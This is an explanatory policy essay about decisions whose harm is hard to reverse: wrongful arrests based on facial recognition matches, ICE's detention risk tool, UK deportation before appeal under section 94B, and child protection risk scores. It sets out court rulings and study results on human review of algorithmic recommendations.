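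The time in custody varied widely in two further cases. Angela Lipps, the Tennessee grandmother, spent nearly six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, where she says she had never been. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* adds that part of that time was also for unrelated probation violations. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent 15 days in custody over a false cheque in Kentucky, according to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account of his lawsuit on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial.

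| Person | Time in custody | Evidence that pointed elsewhere | Losses, mostly by their own account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon | One night | No trace of his car near the scene, five hours from his home | Income, debts, a mugshot still online | ACLU |
| Nick | One night | Someone else had taken his photos from the internet | $45,000 and time with his children | The Florida Trib |
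| Alain Vizcay Osorio | 15 days | He was at work in Nebraska | Liberty, and four months facing charges | Diario Judicial |
| Jalil Richardson | 86 days | Time cards | Job, house, custody of two children | Reason |
| Angela Lipps | Nearly six months | Bank records | Home, car and belongings | Gulf News |

The evidence in the third column mostly existed before the arrest, and an official could have found it in a few hours. But officials had approved these arrests. A detective chose to act on each match, and in several cases a judge signed a warrant. In Dillon's case, according to the ACLU, the police did not tell the court about the evidence in his favour. A judge who sees only what the police select is unlikely to catch this kind of error, so approval protects people only if the approver has the facts that might count against the arrest.

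A witness is not always an independent check either. The police showed Dillon's photograph to a restaurant employee, who picked him out. The ACLU points out that a false match usually looks like the real culprit, because the software selects for resemblance, while the other people in the lineup are chosen because they look like the match. The witness is then likely to pick the innocent person, and the police take this as confirmation of the software's result, though it partly repeats that result.

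*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes that police ask what reliable evidence connects a person to the crime without the software's suggestion. Under this test, a lineup built around the match does not justify an arrest on its own. The Lipps case shows that police can apply the test. Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly looked at the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it.

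A federal judge in Kentucky took a similar view in November 2026, when he let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective go ahead. He ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Osorio still has to prove his claims. The detective's department already had a policy that a match was only a lead, but it did not prevent the arrest.

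A facial recognition system can have a low error rate per face scanned even when many of its alerts are wrong. Eurasia Review cites a trial in which police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and reported eight incorrect alerts, or 0.0009% of the faces. But the software raised only 209 alerts, so about one in 26 was wrong. A police officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the error rate per alert. There is no sign that any of the eight led to a wrongful arrest, and officers there are not allowed to arrest anyone on an alert alone.

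### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

Software can also affect detention by changing which options officials see. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people it wants to deport, introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in 2013. The tool used a person's record and interview answers to rate the danger they posed and their risk of absconding. It then recommended detention or release, or left the question to a supervisor. An officer made the final decision.

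Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed its risk assessment tool in 2017 so that the tool no longer recommended release for anyone. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) traces a series of such changes and argues that the agency kept adjusting the software to match its enforcement policy. Officers could still release people, but without a recommendation from the software. This is the opposite of a rule that lets software approve release by itself but requires a person to decide every refusal.

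According to figures from a lawsuit against ICE's New York office, the office released about 47% of the people the tool rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% from then until September 2019. The software was probably not the only cause, because the Trump administration had ordered stricter enforcement in January 2017 and officers would have known what their superiors wanted. The figures also cover only one office. Still, the tool kept rating people low-risk while the office detained nearly all of them, which suggests that the final human decision had become a formality. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the office to go back to deciding each case on its own facts.

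## Deportation before or after the appeal

A court can prevent a wrongful deportation only if it rules before the flight. Many legal systems therefore give some appeals suspensive effect, which means the authority may not carry out its decision while the appeal is pending. Such an appeal works as a kind of prior approval, because the person cannot be deported until a judge agrees. Without suspensive effect, the review is retrospective, and the authority has to bring back anyone who wins after being deported.

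Britain has tried both arrangements for foreign offenders, and its Parliament wrote irreversible harm into the law that allows removal first.

### Section 94B and serious irreversible harm

In September 2013 Theresa May, then home secretary, told her party's conference that Britain should deport foreign criminals first and hear their appeals later, unless they risked "serious and irreversible harm". Parliament gave her the power by adding section 94B to the Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002. The section took effect in July 2014.

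British law normally requires the home secretary to deport a foreigner sentenced to at least 12 months in prison, unless deportation would breach the person's human rights. Many offenders invoke Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The home secretary could already make people appeal from abroad if their claims were clearly unfounded. Section 94B extended this power to arguable claims. She used it by issuing a certificate, which people could contest only through judicial review.

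The Home Secretary could issue a certificate allowing a person's removal before the end of their appeal if she considered that this would not breach their human rights. One permitted ground was that the person would not meanwhile face "a real risk of serious irreversible harm". The phrase came from the European Court of Human Rights, which can ask a state to halt a removal when the applicant faces an imminent risk of irreparable damage. The UK Supreme Court explained in *R (Kiarie) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2017) that Parliament meant irreversible harm as one example of a breach, but the Home Office had presented it to caseworkers as the whole test.

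Two men challenged their certificates. Kiarie, a Kenyan with drugs convictions, had lived in Britain since he was three. Officials reasoned that he was 20 and healthy, that English was an official language in Kenya, and that he could keep in touch with his parents and siblings through "modern means of communication". Byndloss, a Jamaican who had committed a drugs offence, had seven or eight children in Britain, but officials did not accept that he had a genuine relationship with any of them. They invited neither man to comment before issuing his certificate. The Home Office would not normally have considered readmitting either man within ten years.

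An organisation choosing which of its decisions need approval first might well adopt a test like the one the caseworkers used. The test failed here because it covered harm to the person but not harm to the appeal. A few months in Kenya could ruin a healthy young man's chance of proving that he should have been allowed to stay, even if they did not ruin his life.

### Appealing from another country

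The Supreme Court unanimously quashed both certificates in June 2017. Lord Wilson, who wrote the main judgment, asked whether an appeal from abroad could be effective and found obstacles at every stage.

Legal aid did not generally cover Article 8 cases, so many appellants would probably have to represent themselves. Even those with a lawyer would find it hard to give instructions, especially during the hearing.

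People deported before their appeals would also struggle to gather evidence. A foreign offender needs very compelling reasons to defeat deportation, and usually has to show that he has reformed or that his children depend on him. Once he leaves, his probation officer closes the file and may not write a report. A consultant psychiatrist told the court that he had never tried to assess the risk posed by someone he could see only on a screen. A social worker would have little to report without seeing the father with his children.

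After immigration officials released Byndloss from detention in 2015, an independent social worker reported that he had frequent contact with all eight of his children and a loving relationship with each. This contradicted the home secretary's finding, and the social worker could hardly have made the same observations if Byndloss had been in Jamaica.

The Home Office replied that appellants could give evidence by video. Lord Wilson accepted that this might be enough if they could realistically arrange it, but the tribunal had no money for the equipment and expected appellants to supply it at both ends. In 2016 the charity Bail for Immigration Detainees spent £492 on a laptop and projector so that a British hearing centre could see a client in Nigeria. A friend of the client, who was a lawyer, supervised the other end without charge. For Kiarie, a video room in Nairobi would have cost £1,680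 for the seven hours his solicitors thought he needed. An appellant might also need the foreign state's consent, and the tribunal might refuse to adjourn if the connection failed. In a survey of the tribunal's judges, 66% rated its IT equipment as poor.

Between July 2014 and the end of 2016, the home secretary issued 1,175 certificates. Only 72 people had appealed from abroad by then, and none had won by February 2017, though a few cases may still have been open. If each appeal had a one in ten chance of success, all 72 would fail only about once in 2,000 times. Success was therefore rare, but the figures do not show why. Appeals from abroad may have been hard to present, or foreign offenders may seldom have had the compelling reasons the law requires.

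Removal can also weaken the claim. The Home Office estimated that an appeal from abroad would take about five months, so by the hearing the appellant would have lived apart from his family for at least that long. The tribunal might then correctly find that they are less close than before. Lord Wilson called this a substantial concern but did not rely on it. Anyone sorting decisions by reversibility should take it seriously, because a wrong removal can weaken the family ties that would have been grounds for overturning it.

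The certificates were quashed because the home secretary had not shown that removal before the appeal struck a fair balance. The Court of Appeal had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier. According to Khan's *Case Comment* (2017), it thought an appeal from abroad would satisfy Article 8 in most criminal deportation cases, partly because the tribunal could adjust its procedures.

The ruling did not strike down section 94B or require every appellant to stay in Britain. Lord Carnwath, who agreed with the result, thought that temporary removal would not in itself disproportionately damage the men's family lives. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Foreign criminals' deportation ruled unlawful* (2017), he saw no reason in principle why modern video could not work if the facilities and money were available. Garden Court North Chambers, in *Supreme Court finds that deport first appeal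 later power results in unfairness*, nonetheless found it difficult to see how the section could survive.

### The scheme's return

The section survived the ruling. In *AJ (Nigeria)* (2018), the Upper Tribunal drew on the ruling to set out what judges must ask when hearing appeals from abroad: whether removal has deprived the appellant of legal help or impaired professional evidence, whether the appellant needs to give live evidence, and whether a video link would be good enough. If the appeal cannot be fair without the appellant in the room, the judge should say so and adjourn.

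The government revived the scheme in 2023 for eight countries, including Nigeria and Albania. In August 2025 it extended the list to 23, including Kenya, where officials had tried to send Kiarie (Home Office, *More foreign criminals to be deported before appeals heard*). The Home Office said that appellants could join their hearings by video, but its announcement did not say who would pay for the equipment or how appellants would obtain reports from probation officers and social workers. A reliable link provided by the government would answer part of Lord Wilson's objection, but a psychiatrist would still have to assess the appellant by video.

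Meanwhile, people appealing from inside Britain have had to wait longer. IMA (2026), the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, cites an average wait of 54 weeks in early 2025. By July 2026 it was 61 weeks, with more than 150,000 immigration and asylum appeals outstanding, according to the Home Office's *New independent appeals body to speed up removals*. Asylum cases made up most of the backlog. Bell (2026), in *The Immigration and Asylum Bill, Part 1*, reports more than 120,000 asylum appellants waiting in June. In the first quarter of 2026 the tribunal took an average of 67 weeks on asylum appeals and 71 on human rights appeals.

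In 2024 the tribunal allowed a little under half of the asylum appeals it decided. That rate can't be assumed for foreign offenders, who face a harder legal test, and it excludes people who never appealed. But if nearly half of a group's appeals succeed, removing people before their hearings would mean many wrongful removals.

In August 2026 the government introduced a 24-week target for some appeals, including those of people in asylum accommodation and some offenders who are not in detention. GMIAU's *The new 24-week timeframe for certain immigration and asylum appeals* (2026) points out that the target does not apply to appeals from abroad. People whom the Home Office removes before their appeals are heard therefore have no such assurance of a quick decision, although delay may harm them more.

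### A new appeals body and earlier notices

The government wants to go further with the Immigration and Asylum Bill, which would create an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority to replace the tribunal that now hears these cases. The Home Office expects the authority to start work in late 2027. The Commons passed the bill by 290 votes to 94 on 17 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's House of Commons passes controversial immigration Bill*. The bill reached the House of Lords the next day and was still there in late November, so it was not yet law.

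The UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, as sent to the Lords, would let the home secretary appoint the authority's chair and its first chief executive, who would appoint the adjudicators. The home secretary is also the opposing party in these appeals and could ask the authority to hear particular cases sooner. The bill would forbid ministers from trying to influence individual decisions, and the Home Office says those decisions will be fully independent.

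Public Law Project's *Immigration and Asylum Bill 2026 Commons Second Reading Briefing* (2026) urges MPs to oppose the bill, and the Bar Council's *Second Reading Briefing Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026) objects that some adjudicators would need no legal qualification. The Bar Council's objection matters because the value of suspensive effect, which delays deportation until the appeal is decided, depends on the adjudicator's independence and skill.

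Shortly before the Commons vote, the government also proposed that adjudicators should decide whether a case needs a hearing. Nairametrics (2026) reports that hearings would be remote unless the adjudicator thought this inappropriate. At present a judge decides whether to hold a remote hearing, under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Remote Participation Guidance* (2026). Lord Wilson regarded evidence on screen as second best, and his reasons apply whether the witness is in Leeds or Lagos. But an appellant in Leeds can meet a lawyer and a social worker and goes home to the family afterwards, so a remote hearing does much less damage than removal.

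The new removal notices would shorten the time between an unsuccessful appeal and removal. A clause in UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill, As Amended (Amendment Paper)* (2026) would let the Home Office warn people of removal while their appeals were still open. If it did so at least five working days before their appeal rights ran out, it could remove them at any time in the following six months. It would have to give them a second notice with the date and destination, but the clause sets no minimum time between that notice and the flight. The bill that the Commons sent to the Lords contained a clause with the same title.

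This would not abolish suspensive effect, because the Home Office would still have to wait for the appeal. But people who lose sometimes have good reasons to go back to court, for instance if a war has begun in the country they are to be sent to. Someone who learns on Tuesday evening that their flight leaves on Wednesday has little time to find a lawyer. The government argues that many last-minute claims only serve to delay removal. A fixed minimum between the second notice and the flight, even two or three days, would protect the genuine claims while delaying removals only slightly.

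### The European rule

For the European Court of Human Rights, whether an appeal must suspend removal depends on the harm the person fears. *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007) concerned an Eritrean who had sought asylum at a Paris airport. The court held that a person who faces a real risk of torture or ill-treatment must have a remedy that suspends removal automatically, because the damage would be irreversible. French judges could already suspend removals, and officials usually waited for them to rule, but the court required a legal guarantee. The same rule applies when removal threatens the person's life.

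Claims about family life receive less protection. In *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), police in French Guiana arrested a Brazilian man whose family lived there. He challenged his removal order the next day, and officials removed him to Brazil about 50 minutes later. A French court annulled the order that autumn. The European court found that France had denied him an effective remedy, because no judge could have examined his case in that time. It declined to require automatic suspension in every family case, but held that states must give people an effective opportunity to challenge removal, with a thorough and independent examination. Whether that requires suspension depends on the circumstances.

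In *Khlaifia v. Italy* (2016), the court applied similar reasoning to Tunisians whom Italy had returned from Lampedusa. They complained of collective expulsion, which the Convention forbids, but did not claim they would face death or ill-treatment in Tunisia. The court held that Italy did not have to suspend their removal automatically.

The EU's Court of Justice set a stricter rule for asylum seekers in *Gnandi* (2018). Belgium had ordered a Togolese man to leave soon after refusing him asylum. The court allowed states to issue such orders immediately, but only if the orders have no legal effect until the deadline for a first appeal has passed or a court has decided the appeal. Until then, the state may not detain the person for removal. Later that year the court held that EU law did not require automatic suspension of removal during a second appeal. The EU's newer asylum procedures regulation,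 which began to apply in June 2026, ends automatic suspension in several kinds of case, including many fast-track cases, but applicants can ask a court to let them stay.

The rule is easy to apply because it sorts cases by the harm alleged, so officials do not have to predict what will happen to each family. Some judges in *De Souza Ribeiro* would also have suspended removal whenever a migrant claimed to face irreversible damage to family life. They had a point, since a parent who misses two years of a small child's life cannot get them back. But nearly every long-settled appellant could claim such damage, while fewer can plausibly claim a risk of torture. The court's rule allows some irreparable family losses so that states can remove more people quickly, which is easier to defend if appeals take weeks than if they take more than a year.

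### American courts and the promise to bring people back

In the United States, an appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, automatically postpones deportation. Since 1996, federal court review has not automatically postponed it. Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian seeking asylum, therefore had to ask a federal court to postpone his deportation while it reviewed his case.

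The Supreme Court ruled in *Nken v. Holder* (2009) that judges should decide requests to delay deportation during an appeal with their ordinary test for postponing an order, which includes irreparable injury. The government had wanted a stricter test. But the Court added that removal is "not categorically irreparable", so people have to show what harm they themselves would suffer. It reasoned that deported people could continue their cases from abroad and that, if they won, the government would help them return and restore their previous status.

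The Court took the second reason from the government's brief, which said that the government provided this help as a matter of policy and practice. Immigrants' lawyers doubted that and sued for the records. In April 2012 the government told the Court it was no longer confident that the process had worked as consistently as the brief implied. ICE had issued a written directive on returns two months earlier, three years after the ruling. The directive covers people who regain permanent residence by winning their case or who need to be present for it to continue, and it does not promise to pay their fares. The Court has not revised its opinion.

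Kilmar Abrego Garcia's case tested that promise. He lived in Maryland with his wife and children, and an immigration judge had ruled in 2019 that the government could not send him to El Salvador, because a gang was likely to persecute him there. On 15 March 2025 ICE sent him there anyway, and the Salvadoran government put him in a prison for alleged gang members. US officials admitted in court that this was an "administrative error", but argued that they could not make El Salvador release him. On 10 April the Supreme Court required the government to facilitate his release. He returned on 6 June, 83 days after his removal, to face criminal charges of smuggling migrants, which he denied. He said prison guards in El Salvador had beaten him and deprived him of sleep, which the Salvadoran government disputed.

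His case undermines the assumption that a government can readily undo a removal. He was free before ICE deported him and was jailed when he returned. The case does not contradict the legal rule in *Nken*, because he was not waiting for an appeal and ICE had no right to send him to El Salvador at all. Three justices observed that the government's argument implied it could deport and imprison anyone, even a citizen, without consequence as long as it acted before a court could intervene.

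Returns can also go fairly smoothly. The same spring, a federal judge ordered the government to bring back a Guatemalan man known in court as O.C.G., and officials flew him back 12 days later. He was in hiding, but no foreign government was holding him. How easily a removal can be reversed therefore depends partly on who controls the person afterwards, and a US court has no power over a Salvadoran prison. The Court was right that some removals are reversible, but an official often cannot know beforehand which ones will be.

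### Reasons to remove people first

Governments have four main reasons for removing people before their appeals: delay, cost, absconding and public safety.

Ministers argue that some people appeal only to stay longer, and use the time to build family ties that strengthen their claims. Lord Wilson replied that tribunals can refuse unjustified delays. That answer is weaker when the tribunal itself takes over a year, since people can marry and have children in that time without any plan to abuse the system. A better answer is to give those ties less weight. Under the act that created section 94B, courts should also give little weight to a private life or a relationship with a partner that someone established while in Britain unlawfully.

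Cost is also a serious reason to deport people before their appeals. The home secretary told the Commons that Britain had spent £4.7 billion on asylum support in one year, according to a copy of the debate in Westminster Brief's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*. That sum covered people waiting for a first decision as well as appellants, so letting appellants stay until their appeals are decided accounts for only part of it. Faster appeals would also save much of the money spent on appellants, because cutting the average wait from 61 weeks to 24 would remove about 60% of the waiting time and roughly the same share of the support paid during it.

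Some people who lose their appeals disappear before officials can remove them, which a prisoner taken straight from jail to the airport cannot do. Governments can detain appellants or make them report regularly, but detention also does harm that is hard to undo. Someone with a family in Britain and a reasonable chance of winning has more reason to turn up than someone with neither, so the argument for removing people before their appeal is strongest when the appeal is unlikely to succeed. The law already allows removal first in such cases, through certificates for clearly unfounded claims.

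Lord Wilson took the risk of new crimes more seriously than the risk of delay, but held that the public interest in an effective appeal could outweigh it. Lord Carnwath was more sympathetic to the government and thought judges should also give weight to Parliament's wish to deport offenders quickly, whether or not the offenders were likely to reoffend while they waited.

Whether removal should wait for the appeal depends mostly on how often appeals succeed and how long they take. The case for waiting is very strong for asylum seekers, because many win and those wrongly removed can be killed. The arguments are more evenly balanced for offenders with family claims. Video links would make it easier to defend removing people before their appeals, but only if they could also get lawyers and expert reports while abroad, and if the Home Office reliably brought back those who won.

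Pausing deportation during an appeal helps only people who appeal. Of the 1,175 people who received certificates under section 94B, 1,103 had filed no appeal from abroad by the end of 2016. Some probably accepted the decision, but others may have lacked money or a lawyer, or not known how to appeal. Someone whose permit a computer has wrongly recorded as expired may also not appeal if the letter goes to an old address. This matters more now that the Home Office uses software to recommend cases for enforcement. An official who checks the file before every removal can catch mistakes that no one has appealed against.

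## Child protection risk scores and the removal of children

American child protection agencies do not let software take children from their parents, but some use it to score families when they are first reported. Several people then decide in turn whether to investigate, whether to ask a court to act, and whether to place the child in foster care. Because the score is produced well before a removal, which is the gravest harm, people disagree about whether it needs the same scrutiny.

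### From a phone call to a foster home

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) describe how a large Colorado county, where they tested a risk score, handles reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. About three-quarters of the reports come from people legally required to make them, such as teachers, doctors and police officers. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. On the next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers reads it, looks up the family's history and agrees on whether to send an investigator.

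The county investigates about 30% of reports, compared with a national average of about 50%. Families who are not investigated often never learn that anyone reported them. In an investigation, an investigator visits the home, speaks to the children and adults, and decides whether the evidence supports the allegation and whether the family needs help. The investigator recommends removing the child only in extreme cases. The county removed about 2% of the children reported during the 17-month trial.

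Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, investigated about 45% of the reports on which they had a choice, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Of those investigations, 21% led the agency to open a case, 23% concerned a family with a case already open, and 56% went no further.

| Stage | Who decides | Share that goes further |
|---|---|---|
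| Decision to investigate, when staff see the score | Team of social workers in Colorado; call screener, sometimes with a supervisor, in Allegheny | 30% in Colorado; about 45% in Allegheny |
| Home visit | Investigator | 44% of investigations in Allegheny, including families with a case already open |
| Removal to foster care | A judge, or officials acting first in an emergency | About 2% of all reported children in Colorado |

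National figures are similar. In 2022, the US Children's Bureau counted reports concerning 7.5 million children, and about 187,000 children entered foster care, or one for every 40 children reported. The comparison is rough because some children enter foster care without a hotline report.

### The Allegheny score

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It calculates a risk score from hundreds of items in the county's records about the people named in a report, including past contact with child protection, time in jail or on juvenile probation, mental health and addiction treatment, and public benefits. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse or severe neglect whatever the score, so the tool mostly affects reports of less severe neglect.

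Allegheny County (2019) explained that the tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and call screeners saw the higher of the two scores. Scores run from 1 to 20, and each covers 5% of the children in the older records that the developers used for testing. A score of 20 therefore means that the child's estimated risk is in the top 5%, but fewer than half of the children who score 20 are removed.

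The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool, describes how the score is used. If anyone in the household scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. If everyone scores 12 or less and all the children are at least seven, the tool recommends not investigating. Call screeners decide the remaining cases themselves.

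The highest score in a household applies to everyone in it. In a hypothetical case from the audit, a report concerns a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings aged 10 and 15 who score 10 and 18. The 15-year-old's score puts the whole family in the high-risk group, although the report was about the youngest child.

Staff in Allegheny County need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating a high-scoring family. That makes sense if missing a child in danger is the worse mistake, but it means the county requires no extra approval when staff choose to investigate.

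The tool also predicts what the agency will do, which is an imperfect guide to what will happen to the child. Philadelphia City Council's *Special Committee on Child Separations in Philadelphia* (2022) reports that in 2017 the city removed 8.5 children per thousand, three times the rate in New York and four times the rate in Chicago, without evidence that its children were safer. A tool trained on Philadelphia's records would probably predict a higher chance of removal for a family than one trained on Chicago's, even if the children were in equal danger.

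Allegheny County still uses the tool. In late October 2026, the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described it as a support for call screeners and supervisors. It described the score as an estimate of a child's likelihood of harm within two years, which is looser than the county's 2019 description. The county moved to a second version in December 2018 and was using a third by 2023.

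HRDAG (2023), a group of statisticians who worked with the ACLU on its audit, reports that the US Justice Department became concerned that the tool permanently flagged parents with disabilities. *The Number That Knocks*, the advocacy newsletter of the PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), reports that a federal inquiry has been open since 2022 with no published findings, and that the federal government offered states $6 million in 2026 to pilot similar tools.

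### Workers who overruled the score

Soon after the Allegheny tool went live, a fault caused it to miscalculate some of the inputs to its scores. Screeners sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues examine how people responded to wrong scores in real cases. The study covered 11,802 reports, with decisions from before the tool's introduction and after it, up to December 2017.

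Among families for whom the tool displayed a score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, but only about 30% of the others. The screeners had evidently noticed something that the displayed score left out. The results of the investigations also supported their choices, since more than half of the investigations of families whose displayed score was too low led to services, compared with 15% for the others in that range.

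Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families flagged for a default investigation and 57% of those flagged by mistake, even though a supervisor could override the default. Some of the wrongly flagged families probably warranted an investigation anyway, since the errors were often small.

Screeners in Allegheny were well placed to notice wrong scores because they could look up the correct records themselves, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have only worked with a score might do worse. The study also measured error against the score that the tool should have produced, and even that score can be wrong about a family.

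Screeners also narrowed the tool's racial gap in investigations, according to a 2022 paper by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work on 35,697 children after the county supplied better data. If the county had investigated exactly those children whom the tool rated high-risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of the Black children and 50% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners who used the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

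However, the gap was already only 7.8 points before the tool arrived, so the screeners seem mostly to have kept their old pattern, and the tool neither closed the gap nor widened it much. The first analysis also found the tool 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners, but the second, using the new data, found it 2 points less accurate. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

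More recent evidence suggests that staff use scores selectively. Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. This eases the concern that staff follow scores blindly, but they pay the most attention to extreme scores, which are the ones that trigger a default.

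Staff also find it harder to use a score selectively if they do not know what it contains. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes earlier research on Allegheny's call screeners, who received so little information about the tool that they made a game of working out how it behaved.

### Scores built on a family's past

The ACLU audit used county records from 2010 to 2014 and information about the version of the tool in use in 2021. Its main objection is that parents cannot change much of what raises their score. The score permanently reflects whether a parent was ever in the county jail, even if the case never led to a conviction, and whether they were ever eligible for certain public benefits. The county's mental health records also include families who use public services but not those who pay for private therapy.

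In the records, 27% of the reports on Black households included someone with a history of juvenile probation, compared with 9% for other households. Under the household scoring rule, the tool would have put 33% of Black households in the high-risk group, compared with 20% of other households.

The auditors then rebuilt the tool without the probation data. They measured how likely it was to rank a child who was later removed above one who was not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This probability fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Leaving out the mental health data made similarly little difference.

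An agency has little reason to keep a contested piece of information in the tool if dropping it would barely reduce accuracy, even though a screener who looks up the same records by hand may hold the same things against the family. A supervisor reviewing one family's score would not notice this fault, which is a reason to audit the whole system as well.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills tested whether a score makes children safer, which neither the Allegheny studies nor the audit could show. The trial included 4,681 children. Like Allegheny's tool, the one they tested predicted foster care within two years on a scale from 1 to 20, but it used less data and did not use the new allegation. The researchers randomly assigned which households' scores the social workers could see. No score forced an investigation, and the investigators who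 visited families did not receive the scores.

In statewide hospital records starting 30 days after each report, children whose scores the team could see had 21% fewer hospital visits involving an injury, a fall from about 17 per 100 children to 13. An index of six kinds of hospital visit that often go with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The share of children with the worst records fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, or about 20 fewer children.

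The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The result for the index would arise by chance about one time in 20 if the tool had no effect, and the result for injuries somewhat more often. The finding about the worst records is statistically stronger, but the researchers did not plan that test in advance. They also corrected an earlier version that had reported highly significant reductions in health gaps between groups. After the correction, the gaps still appear to shrink, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out no change.

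The workers made better choices about which families to investigate, and the children they decided not to investigate had fewer later hospital visits than similar children in the other group. The county did not carry out more investigations, and the workers did not simply investigate the families with higher scores. Their notes suggest that seeing a summary of a family's past left them more time to consider what had changed, such as who now had custody.

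The law did not allow the researchers to test the tool deciding alone, so they estimated the result from the control group. They assumed the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, and made other choices that favoured the software. Even then it did no better than social workers who could see the score. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than people did.

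The trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change in removals, so its finding of no significant effect does not show that scores leave removals unchanged. Other agencies have since adopted similar tools.

### Children whom nobody visits

Failing to protect a child from danger can be as irreversible as removing a child from home. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that Allegheny County's hotline takes 15,000 calls a year, more than the county can investigate, and that missing a real danger can lead to a child's death. Grimon and Mills calculated from California records that most children whom investigators confirmed as victims for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

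Software has sometimes failed badly at finding these children. *The Number that Knocks* (2026), from the advocacy newsletter Project Milk Carton, reports that Illinois bought a tool that gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90% probability of death or serious injury. It rated 369 children under nine as certain to die or be seriously injured. Several children whose deaths made the news had not been rated high-risk, and the state dropped the tool in 2017.

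A pilot in Los Angeles found 171 of the highest-risk cases but produced 3,829 false alarms, about 22 for every case it found. Having many false alarms for each correct one is a common problem when predicting rare events. The county abandoned that project but later adopted a different one, which it said had improved child safety.

Removing more children does not clearly solve the problem either. Philadelphia's committee argued that the city's high removal rate overloaded caseworkers and made them less likely to find the few children in real danger. The committee, which set out to examine excessive removals, offered this as an explanation and did not measure the effect. Software that produces thousands of false alarms can also overload an agency, because investigators sent to check them have less time for other cases.

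Complaints seldom reveal these omissions, but an agency can look for them by regularly checking the later hospital records of children it chose not to investigate, as the Colorado researchers did once. In the trial, uninvestigated children with a score of 20 had far more hospital visits than average when workers could not see their scores, and only slightly more when workers could.

### Can a child's return undo a removal?

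Even if a court sends a child home, the family cannot recover the months apart, and a baby may by then treat the foster parents as its family. Federal law can also make the separation permanent. Since 1997 it has generally required states to ask a court to end the parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care, with exceptions such as when a relative is looking after the child. Ending those rights allows someone else to adopt the child, and courts rarely reverse the decision. A removal that could have been reversed can therefore become final because the parents took too long to win their case or meet the court's conditions.

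That makes removal irreversible, but it may still do more good than harm. Economists have studied whether it does by comparing similar children who happened to be assigned a strict or a lenient investigator, the same method used to study bail judges.

Doyle (2007), in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes*, found that children in Illinois on the borderline of removal tended to do better if they stayed at home. Those placed in care were more likely to become delinquent and to have children as teenagers, and they earned less. He later found that their adult arrest rate was two to three times that of the children who stayed at home. His estimates were large and imprecise, and he advised caution about their size. By contrast, Gross and Baron (2022), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, found that foster care in Michigan roughly halved the chance that a child would be reported again for maltreatment,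 and improved school attendance and maths scores. In a separate paper they found that it also reduced adult crime, so the results from the two states do not differ only because the researchers measured different outcomes.

The disagreement probably has several causes. Doyle studied school-age children from poor families in the 1990s, when Illinois had unusually many children in foster care and kept them there for a long time. The Michigan children entered care mostly in the 2010s and usually returned to their parents within a couple of years. Their gains appeared mainly after they went home, which suggests their parents had improved in the meantime. Borderline children in a state that removes few children may also be in much more danger at home than those in a state that removes many, where the danger in borderline cases is fairly mild.

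Both results could be right for their time and place. Neither covers the clearest cases, because strict and lenient investigators alike remove a child with broken bones and leave one who is obviously safe. The studies also don't estimate the harm to a family in which the allegation was false, or count what the parents lose. An average gain in test scores among borderline children does not compensate a family that should never have been separated.

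### Emergency removal and the prompt hearing

When a child may die before a judge can hear the case, waiting could be a worse mistake than removing the child wrongly. State laws therefore allow police officers, and in many states caseworkers, to take a child without a court order if the danger is immediate. A judge must then hear the case quickly, in Pennsylvania within 72 hours. If officials there wrongly remove a child on Friday evening, a judge can send the child home by Monday evening.

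Removing a child before a hearing is defensible because the hearing follows quickly. It would be much harder to justify if parents had to wait as long as immigration appellants do in Britain. The hearing also has to properly test the grounds for removal. At this first hearing, the judge may have little beyond the caseworker's account, and parents have had only a few days to find evidence, so the court needs to review the case again soon afterwards.

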